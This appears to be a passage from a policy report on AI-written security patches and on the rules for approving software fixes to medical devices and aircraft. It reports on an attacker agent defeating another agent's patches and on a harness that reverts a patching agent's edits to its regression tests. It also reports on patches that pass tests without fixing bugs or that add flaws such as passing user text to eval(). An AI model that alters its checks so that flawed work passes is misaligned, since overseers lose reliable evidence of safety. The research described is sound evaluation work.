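Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, had one AI agent attack patches written by another instead of asking experts. They used 101 publicly known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent built a working attack, and the other wrote a patch that blocked it. The attacking agent then looked for a different way to exploit the same flaw. Each new attack that worked became a permanent test for later patches, and the system reversed any change the patching agent made to those tests.

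In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. The share ranged from 31% to 47% across four models from different developers. The system did not check whether each new attack was distinct or a variation on an old one, so the researchers treat 41% as an upper limit for distinct attacks, though a variation that works is still a threat to a hospital.

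The calculation for the 10,000 pumps assumed that the first patch would stop the attack completely. If attackers have a 41% chance of getting around it, installing it today prevents only 59% of the expected attacks during the 30 days of verification. The break-even rate then rises from two successful attacks every three days to about one a day. An incomplete patch strengthens the case for waiting, but much less than a patch that often disables pumps would.

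Strengthening the patches after each successful attack helped. The researchers tested the patches against a separate set of handwritten attacks that the agents never saw. Averaged across the vulnerabilities, patches written in a single pass blocked 78% of the attacks that the official fix also blocks, and the full process raised this to 85%. The full process blocked every attack in this set for only 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities. It also raised the average cost per vulnerability from $0.45 to $2.09.

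Human developers also write incomplete fixes. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers demonstrated an attack that still worked after the official fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its developers added a check that each file's destination began with the name of the target folder. But the name `target_EVIL` also begins with `target`, so an attacker could still write files into a neighbouring folder. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

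On average, single-pass AI patches blocked 42% of the attacks that the official fixes had missed, and the full process blocked 63%. A fair comparison therefore requires the error rate of human patches under the same checks, and those patches should probably be tested against the attacking agent too.

### Patches that add vulnerabilities

A patch can also introduce a new vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for this in SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects and the developers' fixes. Most of the reports are unrelated to security. They ran three static analysers on the code before and after each patch, kept the files in which at least two tools found something new, and checked those findings by hand.

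Across about 21,000 reports, Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, added 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 added by the developers when they solved the same problems. In one case the model passed user text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, where the developers had cleaned the text first. The 135 vulnerabilities affected only 131 reports, or 0.6% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the method discards findings that only one tool detects.

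The gap was much narrower for GPT-5.4 nano, a newer and smaller model. On a subset of 2,294 reports, it added three vulnerabilities, while the developers added two. Four agent systems, all running on older models, also worked on this subset. Three added between two and four vulnerabilities each. The fourth, OpenHands, added 44, but 35 of those came from three reports where it had rewritten large parts of the project.

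Vulnerable patches tended to change more files. Most of Llama's vulnerable patches also came from bug reports that lacked code examples, steps to reproduce the problem or a description of the correct behaviour. Certified change control already requires a detailed problem report and favours small changes, so it may reduce the risk of introducing vulnerabilities.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models understand the bugs they repair. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to fix 832 ordinary Java bugs, with one attempt per bug and no tools. Between 21% and 56% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the instructions.

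The researchers then compared a sample of 812 repairs with the developers' own fixes and found what they call a repair hallucination in 73%. The term covers patches that do not compile, fail the tests, or pass the tests but do not do what the developers intended. The 73% is not comparable with the 38% and 46% that Zhang and colleagues found, because the sample includes patches that any test run would reject.

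In 46% of the faulty repairs, the model had changed a part of the program that was not causing the bug. The models were also poor at writing tests. Only 31% to 48% of their new tests correctly failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' corrected version. An agent that writes both the patch and its tests can make the same mistake in each, which lets a faulty patch pass. A manufacturer that wants independent evidence therefore needs tests from another source.

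### From the AI Cyber Challenge to commercial products

DARPA's AIxCC contest is still a useful measure of how fast automated repair improved. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA. These percentages are based on a total of 63 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70, which is why some accounts give 77% and 61%. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, so patches that were merely plausible did not count.

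The well-known figure of $152 is the average cost of any successful task, including finding a flaw or linking a patch to the right report, not the cost of a patch alone. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws that at least one team patched. That figure includes the cost of finding the flaws and a lot of duplicated work. The average patching time of 45 minutes covers the machines' work but not the review afterwards.

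The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11, all in Java. The presentation lists no patches for the six flaws in C, the language of much embedded software. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

Laboratories have since used repair agents to fix public software. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender in October 2025 and reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google then connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its service for fuzzing open-source projects, so that maintainers can receive a proposed patch with the bug report. CodeMender is now also a managed product for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

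These are signs of real use, but the 72 accepted fixes do not give a success rate, because that count excludes any patches that maintainers rejected.

The October 2026 experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues gives a better idea of recent performance. With GLM 5.2, the strongest of the four models, the process produced an acceptable patch for 100 of 101 vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.43 and a median time of 37 minutes. Those patches blocked 92% of the attacks that the official fixes block. The task was easier than the contest in one way, because the agents were told roughly where each flaw was. The models may also have seen some of these public vulnerabilities in training.

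GPT-5.6-luna cost only $0.16 per vulnerability, but it left 35 unrepaired, 26 of them because human reviewers rejected the finished patch.

AI can now produce some patch for a known flaw cheaply and almost routinely, but complete patches are still harder to produce. These error rates all come from models that are smaller or older than the best available in December 2026, and the best models probably write better patches.

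### Embedded and real-time code

None of these studies measured AI patches on a pump, a flight computer or a plant controller. The contest's organisers prepared challenges based on FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, networking software for such devices. They left both out of the scoring because the projects lacked fuzzing harnesses, the programs that feed test inputs to the code.

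Timing is one reason to expect more trouble in embedded code. A motor controller may have to finish each calculation within a millisecond, so a patch that gives the right answer too late is faulty. Ordinary tests check the answer but often ignore the delay. Endless loops were also a problem in the contest, accounting for four of the seven Java flaws on which every system failed. The agents usually cut such loops short, which could leave a pump with half a drug library.

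Memory limits make some small mistakes more serious. A restart clears a memory leak on a web server, but the same leak could make a controller that runs for months with a few hundred kilobytes of memory fail during operation. Enlarging the pump's 256-byte block might also take memory that another function needs.

Small processors often lack the memory to run a sanitizer, so engineers may have to look for flaws in a copy of the program compiled for a desktop computer. On the device itself, an overflow may corrupt data without causing a crash, which leaves the agent with no crash report to start from. Zhang and colleagues found that patching became much harder when the crash report was missing or vague.

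Fixing some flaws also requires specialist knowledge. To patch one flaw correctly, an agent had to understand how a protocol for industrial cameras assigns fixed memory addresses to device functions. The two tools that Zhang and colleagues tested got it wrong.

Test equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, which makes results harder to interpret. Iranmanesh and colleagues classified each attack replay as successful, blocked or inconclusive, and did not count inconclusive runs in a patch's favor. The same rule would suit a pump on a test bench. If the network cable comes loose, the attack fails, and a system that recorded only success or failure would count the patch as good.

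Certified products might be easier to repair than open-source software in one respect. The manufacturer has tests and written requirements that specify how the software should behave, and an AI agent working inside the company could use both. Outside researchers cannot use the tests, which are seldom public. If the pump's requirements gave the maximum message length and its tests included a message of exactly that length, the tests would catch the mistake in the 256-byte check. It is unknown whether this advantage would outweigh the problems of timing, memory and hardware. Finding out would require long-term records of real use. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that only such records can support claims about an AI system's risk in practice.

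## When may a medical device be patched without new approval?

In the United States, a manufacturer can usually release a security patch for a medical device without asking FDA first, unless the patch could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether it could, and must test the patch either way.

Most of this approach comes from FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), guidance on devices already on sale or in use. FDA's guidance on applications for new devices, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), still refers manufacturers to the 2016 document to decide whether a vulnerability calls for a report or a new application. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the February update replaced references to FDA's old quality rules with references to ISO 13485,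 the international standard FDA has now adopted. Both documents are recommendations, although Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against the newer one.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

When a manufacturer learns of a vulnerability, FDA wants it to judge how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly the attack could hurt a patient.

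Manufacturers rarely have data on the likelihood of an attack. In ordinary device safety work, they would then estimate a reasonable worst case or assume the event will happen. FDA accepts both methods but suggests a scoring system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates factors including whether the attacker needs physical access, how complicated the attack is and whether working attack code exists. AI agents can now produce that code quickly, so a flaw that looked hard to exploit may have a working attack a day later, even though the device has not changed.

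Severity has five levels:

| Level | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no professional treatment |
| Serious | Injury that needs professional treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

FDA does not count stolen medical records as patient harm in this context. In one of its examples, a wrong database setting lets an intruder read but not edit patient information on a laboratory analyser, and the manufacturer rates the risk as controlled.

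The manufacturer combines the two judgements and must classify the risk as controlled if the remaining danger to patients is acceptably low, or uncontrolled if it is not. FDA recommends choosing one even in borderline cases, which stops manufacturers from leaving those flaws unclassified. But each manufacturer defines its own boundary, so two companies could rate the same flaw differently.

The rating also depends on the rest of the device's design. FDA gives two examples of a device with an open, unused communication port. In the first, another design feature stops anyone from loading unauthorised software remotely, so an attacker would need physical access and the risk is controlled. In the second, the device has no such feature and the risk is uncontrolled.

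A patch for a controlled risk is a "routine update", even if the manufacturer releases it ahead of its usual schedule. FDA typically does not review it before release, and the manufacturer generally does not have to report it as a correction. The reasoning is that the device was already acceptably safe and the patch only makes it more secure. For the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, the manufacturer lists these changes in its annual report to FDA.

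### The 30-day and 60-day deadlines

FDA expects manufacturers to fix uncontrolled risks as quickly as possible. They must normally report the problem under a regulation on corrections and removals, 21 CFR part 806. The agency does not intend to enforce that requirement if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
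- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers, identifies interim compensating controls and makes a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, it fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix.
- It actively takes part in an information sharing and analysis organisation, a group whose members exchange warnings about threats and vulnerabilities, and gives that group its messages to customers.

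In the 30-day message, the manufacturer has to describe the vulnerability and its likely impact, list any compensating controls, and tell customers that a fix or other protection is on the way. The interim controls should not add more risk than the vulnerability poses.

A manufacturer must meet these deadlines to be excused from reporting. One that needs 90 days can still release its patch, but it then has to file the report. If it leaves the risk uncontrolled, FDA may treat the device as violating the law.

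Both periods start when the manufacturer learns of the flaw, so an agent that writes a patch in an hour leaves almost all 60 days for testing and distribution. Sixty days is still long compared with the three that CISA allows federal agencies for their most dangerous flaws. With the invented figures for the fleet of 10,000 pumps, 60 days of verification is worthwhile only if successful attacks happen less often than about once every three days.

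A compensating control can sometimes be the permanent solution, but in another of FDA's examples it is only temporary. A manufacturer with no patch ready tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, which brings the risk under control. The manufacturer decides that hospitals cannot work that way for long and distributes a patch within 60 days.

### The legal duty to provide patches

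Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, requires manufacturers to supply patches for "cyber devices". These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly enough to include any device with a USB port or a Bluetooth radio, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

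Section 524B requires manufacturers to provide patches for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". They must provide patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle.

FDA's wording is confusing because its examples of a "known unacceptable" vulnerability include some whose risk to patients is controlled, and therefore acceptable. In practice, a manufacturer can wait until its next scheduled release to fix a vulnerability rated as controlled, but it cannot ignore the flaw.

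The law sets no deadline in days for either speed of patching. A manufacturer proposes its own regular cycle and justifies it, mainly by the risk. For example, FDA says a connected thermometer could do less harm than a connected surgical robot, although an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices.

These duties fall on companies that apply to FDA to sell a device or a modified version of one. They do not apply to a pump that FDA cleared before the section took effect in March 2023, unless the manufacturer later makes a change that needs a new application. The 2016 guidance covers these older devices, but it is not binding. The section requires manufacturers only to make patches available, and hospitals have no matching duty to install them.

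### What FDA wants in an update plan

An application for a cyber device must include a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after sale. FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, the sources they will monitor and how often they will check them. The plan should also cover flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and include regular security testing. The manufacturer should state how long it needs to develop and release a patch, how fast it can deliver one to devices, and how it will tell customers.

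FDA also wants the manufacturer to describe the full path an update takes to the device, including any equipment the manufacturer does not control. The manufacturer should consider what happens if the connection fails partway through.

The agency recommends that manufacturers track at least three measures:

- the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that they patch;
- the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it;
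- the time from the release of a patch until it is on every device in use, as far as the manufacturer knows.

Such figures would be more useful than the 491-day average because they separate the manufacturer's delay from the delay in hospitals. But FDA asks for them in applications and annual reports, so outsiders may not see them.

Some of FDA's advice would directly shorten the wait for a patch. FDA suggests that manufacturers keep all the tools they used to build and test the original product, including regression tests and emulators. That would help with old products whose test equipment no longer exists. FDA also suggests releasing security patches separately from new features, and building devices with spare memory and processing power for later fixes.

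### When a software change needs a new 510(k)

Most moderate-risk devices, including infusion pumps, reach the US market through a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

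In FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the agency turns that rule into a series of questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the manufacturer probably needs no new 510(k) and keeps a record of its reasoning.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, the answer is the same.
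3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? Does it require a new or modified safeguard against such harm? If either is true, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance on which the intended use depends? If so, it probably needs one too.

In FDA's example for the first question, a manufacturer discovers a vulnerability, changes the software solely to remove it and finds that the change has no other effect. The manufacturer records the change and needs no clearance. The same applies in another example, where the change adds encryption and a passcode for remote users. The 2026 guidance is a little more cautious, and lists changes to encryption or authentication algorithms among those that may need an application.

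The answer to the second question depends on how well the manufacturer wrote its original specification. In an FDA example, a laboratory analyser wrongly merges new records with old ones. The manufacturer can fix the code and record the change if the code departed from a sound specification, but must go on to the third question if the specification itself was badly worded. Similarly, a pump maker that never specified a maximum message length could not use the second question to justify adding a length check.

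The rules are less clear for the most dangerous flaws. As a general principle, FDA says that a change intended to significantly affect safety, for example "to mitigate a known risk", probably needs a new 510(k). A patch for an uncontrolled vulnerability fits that description, but it may also be a change made solely for cybersecurity. FDA's patch example does not specify whether the risk was controlled. For uncontrolled risks, the 2016 guidance leaves the manufacturer to evaluate whether it needs to apply.

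A fix that needs a 510(k) will probably miss the 60-day deadline, because FDA's target for deciding on one is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's replies. The manufacturer cannot distribute the changed device until FDA clears it, so hospitals have to rely on compensating controls in the meantime.

A manufacturer must also compare each new version with the one FDA last cleared, not just with the previous release. A series of small patches can therefore add up to a change that needs a 510(k), even if none of them would need one alone. This could matter more as AI agents find more flaws to fix. FDA also expects a significant rewrite of the software to need a 510(k), which is a reason to prefer agents that make small changes.

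### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer can also ask FDA to authorise changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan under section 515C of the same Act. Once FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

Section 515C, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, covers planned changes to a device that would otherwise need an application. It also requires that the device remain safe and effective without those changes.

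FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), which covers all types of device, calls for a description of each change, a protocol for testing it with pass criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The plan should contain only a few specific changes. A manufacturer that departs from it would generally be breaking the law. FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in May 2026, but it has finalized a separate version for devices that use AI in their own functions, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

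Section 515C doesn't exclude security changes, so a plan could probably cover some predictable ones. For example, a manufacturer might specify in its plan which encryption algorithm would replace the current one and how it would test the change.

But a plan would be little help with the pump's faulty parser, because the manufacturer did not know about the flaw when it applied and so could not have described the fix. A plan that let an agent repair whatever it finds would be far too general. The manufacturer would also struggle to argue that the device is safe without the change if the change removes an uncontrolled risk. And if the patch only strengthens cybersecurity, the manufacturer probably needs no new application and therefore no plan.

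### What still takes time

Manufacturers must verify and validate a patch whether or not it needs a new 510(k). FDA counts every bug fix, patch and "tweak" as a design change, which the manufacturer must review, approve and document. Under the 2016 guidance, the manufacturer should validate that the fix removes the vulnerability and does not expose the device to other risks.

Since experts have rejected many AI-written patches that passed automatic checks, a manufacturer cannot treat those checks as validation. An AI agent's good average record may not help much, because FDA notes that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. A pump maker could not then dismiss a possible overdose because the agent's patches are usually right.

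For new applications, FDA recommends security tests that include malformed inputs, fuzzing and attempts by skilled testers to break in. The manufacturer should report how independent the testers were from the developers. FDA also recommends both automated analysis and human review of any code that parses data from outside the device, which would include the pump's faulty function. Manufacturers should test inputs at the limits of what their software accepts. Such tests would quickly reveal the mistake in the agent's length check.

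Other work is harder to speed up. The manufacturer may need to run the patched software on real pumps long enough to detect timing faults and memory leaks. It should also assess the vulnerability separately for each software version still in use, since hospitals do not all update at once. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer has to go through the 510(k) questions again.

### The pump patch under both ratings

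Suppose two pump models have the same faulty parser, which an attacker could easily exploit. In the first model, tests show that the motor processor accepts only a short list of safe commands and checks that each drug library is genuine. An attacker who takes over the network processor can cut the pump's connection but not change a dose, so the manufacturer rates the harm as negligible and the risk as controlled. In the second model, the network processor can change the dose directly. An attack could kill a patient, so the risk is uncontrolled.

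| Step | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell hospitals | When the patch is available | Within 30 days, even without a patch |
| Protect pumps in the meantime | Optional | Disconnect them or filter their traffic |
| Check whether a new 510(k) is needed | Probably not, if the patch has no other effect | Less certain, because the patch also mitigates a known risk |
| Verify and validate | Required | Required |
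| Release the patch | In the next regular cycle, or sooner | As soon as possible, and within 60 days for relief from reporting |
| Report to FDA | Generally not required | Required, unless the manufacturer meets all four conditions |

Under either rating, the manufacturer would probably need a 510(k) to release the agent's original patch. The patch drops a valid 256-byte command, so it has an effect beyond cybersecurity and fails the first question. It also creates a new risk of overdose, because the dropped command might be one that lowers a dose limit.

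A manufacturer that found a fault in its patch would correct it rather than apply for clearance, and the corrected patch would probably pass the first question. The greater danger is that the manufacturer misses the fault, treats the patch as a routine update and sends it to every hospital without outside review.

A more careful fix could also take longer to reach hospitals. Suppose the manufacturer adds an alarm that sounds whenever the pump rejects a message. If patients need that alarm to protect them from serious harm, it may count as a new safeguard under the third question and require a 510(k).

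### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also lets manufacturers make many security fixes without prior approval, but under different rules. Notified bodies, which are outside organisations designated by national authorities to certify products, usually assess all but the lowest-risk devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety and performance or the conditions of use. For most others, including infusion pumps, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any planned substantial changes to its own quality system or range of devices.

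The term "significant change" has a narrower use, for devices certified under the EU's older rules. These devices can stay on sale until 2027 or 2028, depending on the type, unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design or intended purpose. EU guidance generally treats security updates and bug fixes as non-significant. But a manufacturer that redesigns an old pump's network software might have to get a new certificate first, so manufacturers have a reason to keep fixes small.

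In the EU, a manufacturer that acts to prevent a serious incident with a device already in use must report this to the national authority, normally beforehand, though in an emergency it can act before reporting. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's offer to waive a report if the manufacturer fixes the problem within 60 days.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the regulation that would let manufacturers agree on a predetermined change control plan with their notified body. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

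### Does FDA forbid patching?

Most security patches for medical devices do not need new FDA approval. FDA has stated since 2016 that it typically does not review routine ones, and the law now requires manufacturers to supply them for newer devices. Hospitals and manufacturers sometimes blame FDA for unpatched devices, claiming that any software change would need new approval.

The belief has some basis, because a few security changes do need clearance and it is hard to tell which ones. FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words such as "significantly" in different ways. A manufacturer that decides against a new 510(k) must keep its reasoning on file, and an FDA inspector can later read it and disagree. A cautious company may therefore apply when it does not need to, or hold small fixes back for one large release.

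Hospitals also depend on the manufacturer because only it has the source code, specifications and test equipment to show that a device still works properly after a patch. A hospital that installs Microsoft's patch on a scanner without waiting for the manufacturer may breach its warranty or service contract.

Newer devices may block a patch that the manufacturer has not signed. FDA recommends that devices reject any update without a valid cryptographic signature, a code that proves who issued the software and that nobody has altered it. This stops attackers from installing their own software, but it would also stop an autonomous defender working for a hospital from installing a patch it had written, even a correct one. The defender would have to send the patch to the manufacturer and protect the device in some other way until a signed version arrived.

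Once the manufacturer releases a patch, the hospital still has to find time to install it. Staff cannot restart a pump while it is delivering a drug, so they have to update each one between patients. If a technician needed 15 minutes for each of the 10,000 pumps in the earlier example, the work would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

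## How is a software fix approved for an aircraft?

Every change to an aircraft's approved design needs approval, even a one-line security fix. An established manufacturer can often approve a minor change itself, under powers the regulator has already granted, while a major change usually goes to the regulator. In both cases the manufacturer must first show that the new version meets the same standard as the old one.

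### What DO-178C requires

The standard for aircraft software is normally DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes an equivalent called ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as a way of meeting their rules, though it is not law. Both agencies approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment.

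The software's design assurance level determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with an independent check | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
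| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major: much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly higher workload | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

At levels A to C, engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones detailed enough to program from. They link each low-level requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This traceability lets an auditor go from a requirement to its tests, or from a line of code to the requirement it implements. If a line has no matching requirement, the engineers must justify it or remove it.

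The AI agent's length check for the infusion pump would fail such an audit because no requirement mentions it. Engineers would have to write a requirement for it. At level D, where manufacturers don't have to trace requirements down to the code, the check might go unnoticed.

### A small example of test coverage

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does not belong there.

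Level A uses the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a flight computer should accept new software only on the ground, and only if a technician has turned on the maintenance switch or the computer is in workshop mode:

```c
if (on_ground && (maint_switch || shop_mode))
    enable_loading();
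```

The three conditions have eight possible combinations. One test is enough to run every statement, and two can make the decision go both ways. MC/DC takes four:

| Test | `on_ground` | `maint_switch` | `shop_mode` | Loading allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

In each of three pairs of tests, only one condition differs and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 2 differ in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 in the switch setting, and tests 3 and 4 in workshop mode. A decision with ten conditions would need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

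If the programmer leaves out the inner brackets, the computer will accept new software in flight whenever workshop mode is on, because C evaluates `&&` before `||`. All four tests still pass and give full MC/DC. To catch the mistake, someone has to test workshop mode in flight, a case they would get from the requirement that software is loaded only on the ground.

The pump's length check has only one condition, so testing it with one short message and one long message would give full coverage but miss the error at 256 bytes. DO-178C separately requires tests at the limits of each input, which would find the error. An AI agent that generates tests until a coverage tool reports 100% has therefore met only one of the objectives.

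### From an edit to an approved change

Suppose an airliner's datalink unit has the same faulty parser as the pump. The unit exchanges text messages with air traffic controllers and the airline, and its software is level C.

The manufacturer starts with a change impact analysis. FAA guidelines on software approval have listed what to examine, including traceability, spare memory and processing time, the flow of data between functions, and the tools that build the program. The tools matter because a newer compiler can change the whole executable program even if an engineer edited only one line of source code.

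The engineers then repeat whatever verification the change affects. For the parser, they would review the new requirement and code, test messages at and near the maximum length on the real hardware, and rerun the earlier tests for functions that use the parser.

Next, the manufacturer classifies the change as minor or major. Under the US rule, 14 CFR 21.93, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. EASA's rule, 21.A.91, is similar. The number of lines of code edited does not matter under either rule.

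EASA's guidance is more specific about software. If a failure could have serious effects, a change to level A or B code is generally major, unless it only adjusts a value within a range the manufacturer has already verified. A change to level C code is major if it is extensive, such as a rewrite for a new processor. The length check in the datalink unit would therefore probably be a minor change in Europe, while the same edit in a flight control computer would be major.

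EASA lets approved design organisations, which include the large manufacturers, classify changes and approve the minor ones. They can also approve certain major changes if EASA has granted them that privilege. The FAA lets manufacturers approve minor changes by an agreed method before sending the agency any data. The datalink fix might therefore need no new decision from a regulator, much like a routine security update to a medical device.

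The manufacturer gives the approved software a new part number and sends airlines a service bulletin with instructions. Technicians load the software, check the part number that the computer reports, and sign the aircraft's records. Airlines also have to track the software versions on spare computers, because a technician who replaces a broken unit with a spare could otherwise put the old software back.

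A service bulletin is usually optional, but a regulator can make the work it describes compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legal order to correct an unsafe condition. Airlines may then fly an affected aircraft only as the directive allows.

### Which systems can change quickly

How fast an airline can get a fix depends mostly on what the software does.

| System | How it changes |
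|---|---|
| Airline and maintenance computers on the ground | The airline can patch them like other office computers, because they are not part of the aircraft's approved design. Equipment that loads software onto aircraft needs more care. |
| Pilots' tablets with charts and performance calculators | The airline tests and controls updates under its operating rules. |
| Seat-back entertainment | Usually level D or E, so most changes are minor. |
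| Navigation database | Airlines load a new edition every 28 days without a new approval of the software that reads it. |
| Datalink and flight management | Usually level C or higher, so a fix needs detailed verification. |
| Flight controls and engine control | Usually level A, so a fix needs the most verification and is generally a major change. |

The navigation database on a certified aircraft computer gets regular, fast updates. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file was also a fast update that the company treated as data, but aviation has more safeguards. Suppliers of navigation data follow a separate standard, DO-200B, and DO-178C requires manufacturers to verify settings files that change how a program behaves.

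Many modern airliners run several programs on one computer, so manufacturers use partitioning to stop a fault in one program from affecting the others. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory and a fixed share of processor time. For example, in every 50-millisecond cycle, it might give 40 milliseconds to a flight management program and 10 to a maintenance program. If the maintenance program enters an endless loop, the operating system suspends it after its 10 milliseconds, and flight management still runs on time. If the maintenance program tries to write to another program's memory, the hardware blocks it.

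A manufacturer can then change the maintenance program without retesting flight management, as long as the new version stays within the same memory and time limits and uses the same messages. The operating system must meet the highest assurance level required of any program it separates.

Even with partitioning, an intruder who takes over the maintenance program could send false data through a permitted channel. Programs on different cores of one processor can also slow each other down by competing for shared memory. Manufacturers therefore also put passenger systems and flight controls on separate networks and restrict what can pass between them.

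### Security standards

DO-178C is mainly about mistakes in development. RTCA and EUROCAE cover deliberate attacks in three other documents:

- DO-326A, or ED-202A (2014), sets out a process for assessing security risks during certification.
- DO-356A, or ED-203A (2018), gives methods for carrying out that process.
- DO-355A, or ED-204A (2020), covers security after delivery, including how airlines handle software, encryption keys and ground equipment.

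In Europe, EASA added security to its certification requirements for new large aeroplanes in 2020 and accepts these documents as a way to comply. A newer set of EU rules, Part-IS, has applied to manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines and maintenance companies since February 2026. These organisations must manage security risks that could affect flight safety, and report serious incidents and vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Part-IS sets no fixed deadline for installing a patch.

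The US still has no general rule of this kind. The FAA writes special conditions for each aircraft design whose electronics its existing regulations do not adequately cover, according to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The manufacturer assesses the risks and must reduce them to the FAA's satisfaction before certification. If safety also depends on what the airline does, the airline must run a network security programme for the aircraft.

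In August 2024 the FAA proposed to replace this case-by-case approach with a standing rule for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*. According to a summary that the US sent to the WTO's *Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the rule is meant to make certification cheaper and quicker at the same level of safety. As of June 2026, the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and GAO still described the rule as a proposal in July.

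GAO knew of no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. As with medical devices, the absence of known attacks is a reason not to rush a fix into a critical system. But GAO warned that the growing number of connections between avionics and other systems gives attackers more opportunities.

A regulator can also order a compensating control. In February 2026 the FAA required owners of certain Bombardier jets to fit locks on network interfaces to prevent unauthorised access, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026) reports that owners had six months from March 4 to comply.

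### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

Airlines corrected the flight control software on thousands of Airbus aircraft in one weekend in November 2025 while following the certification rules.

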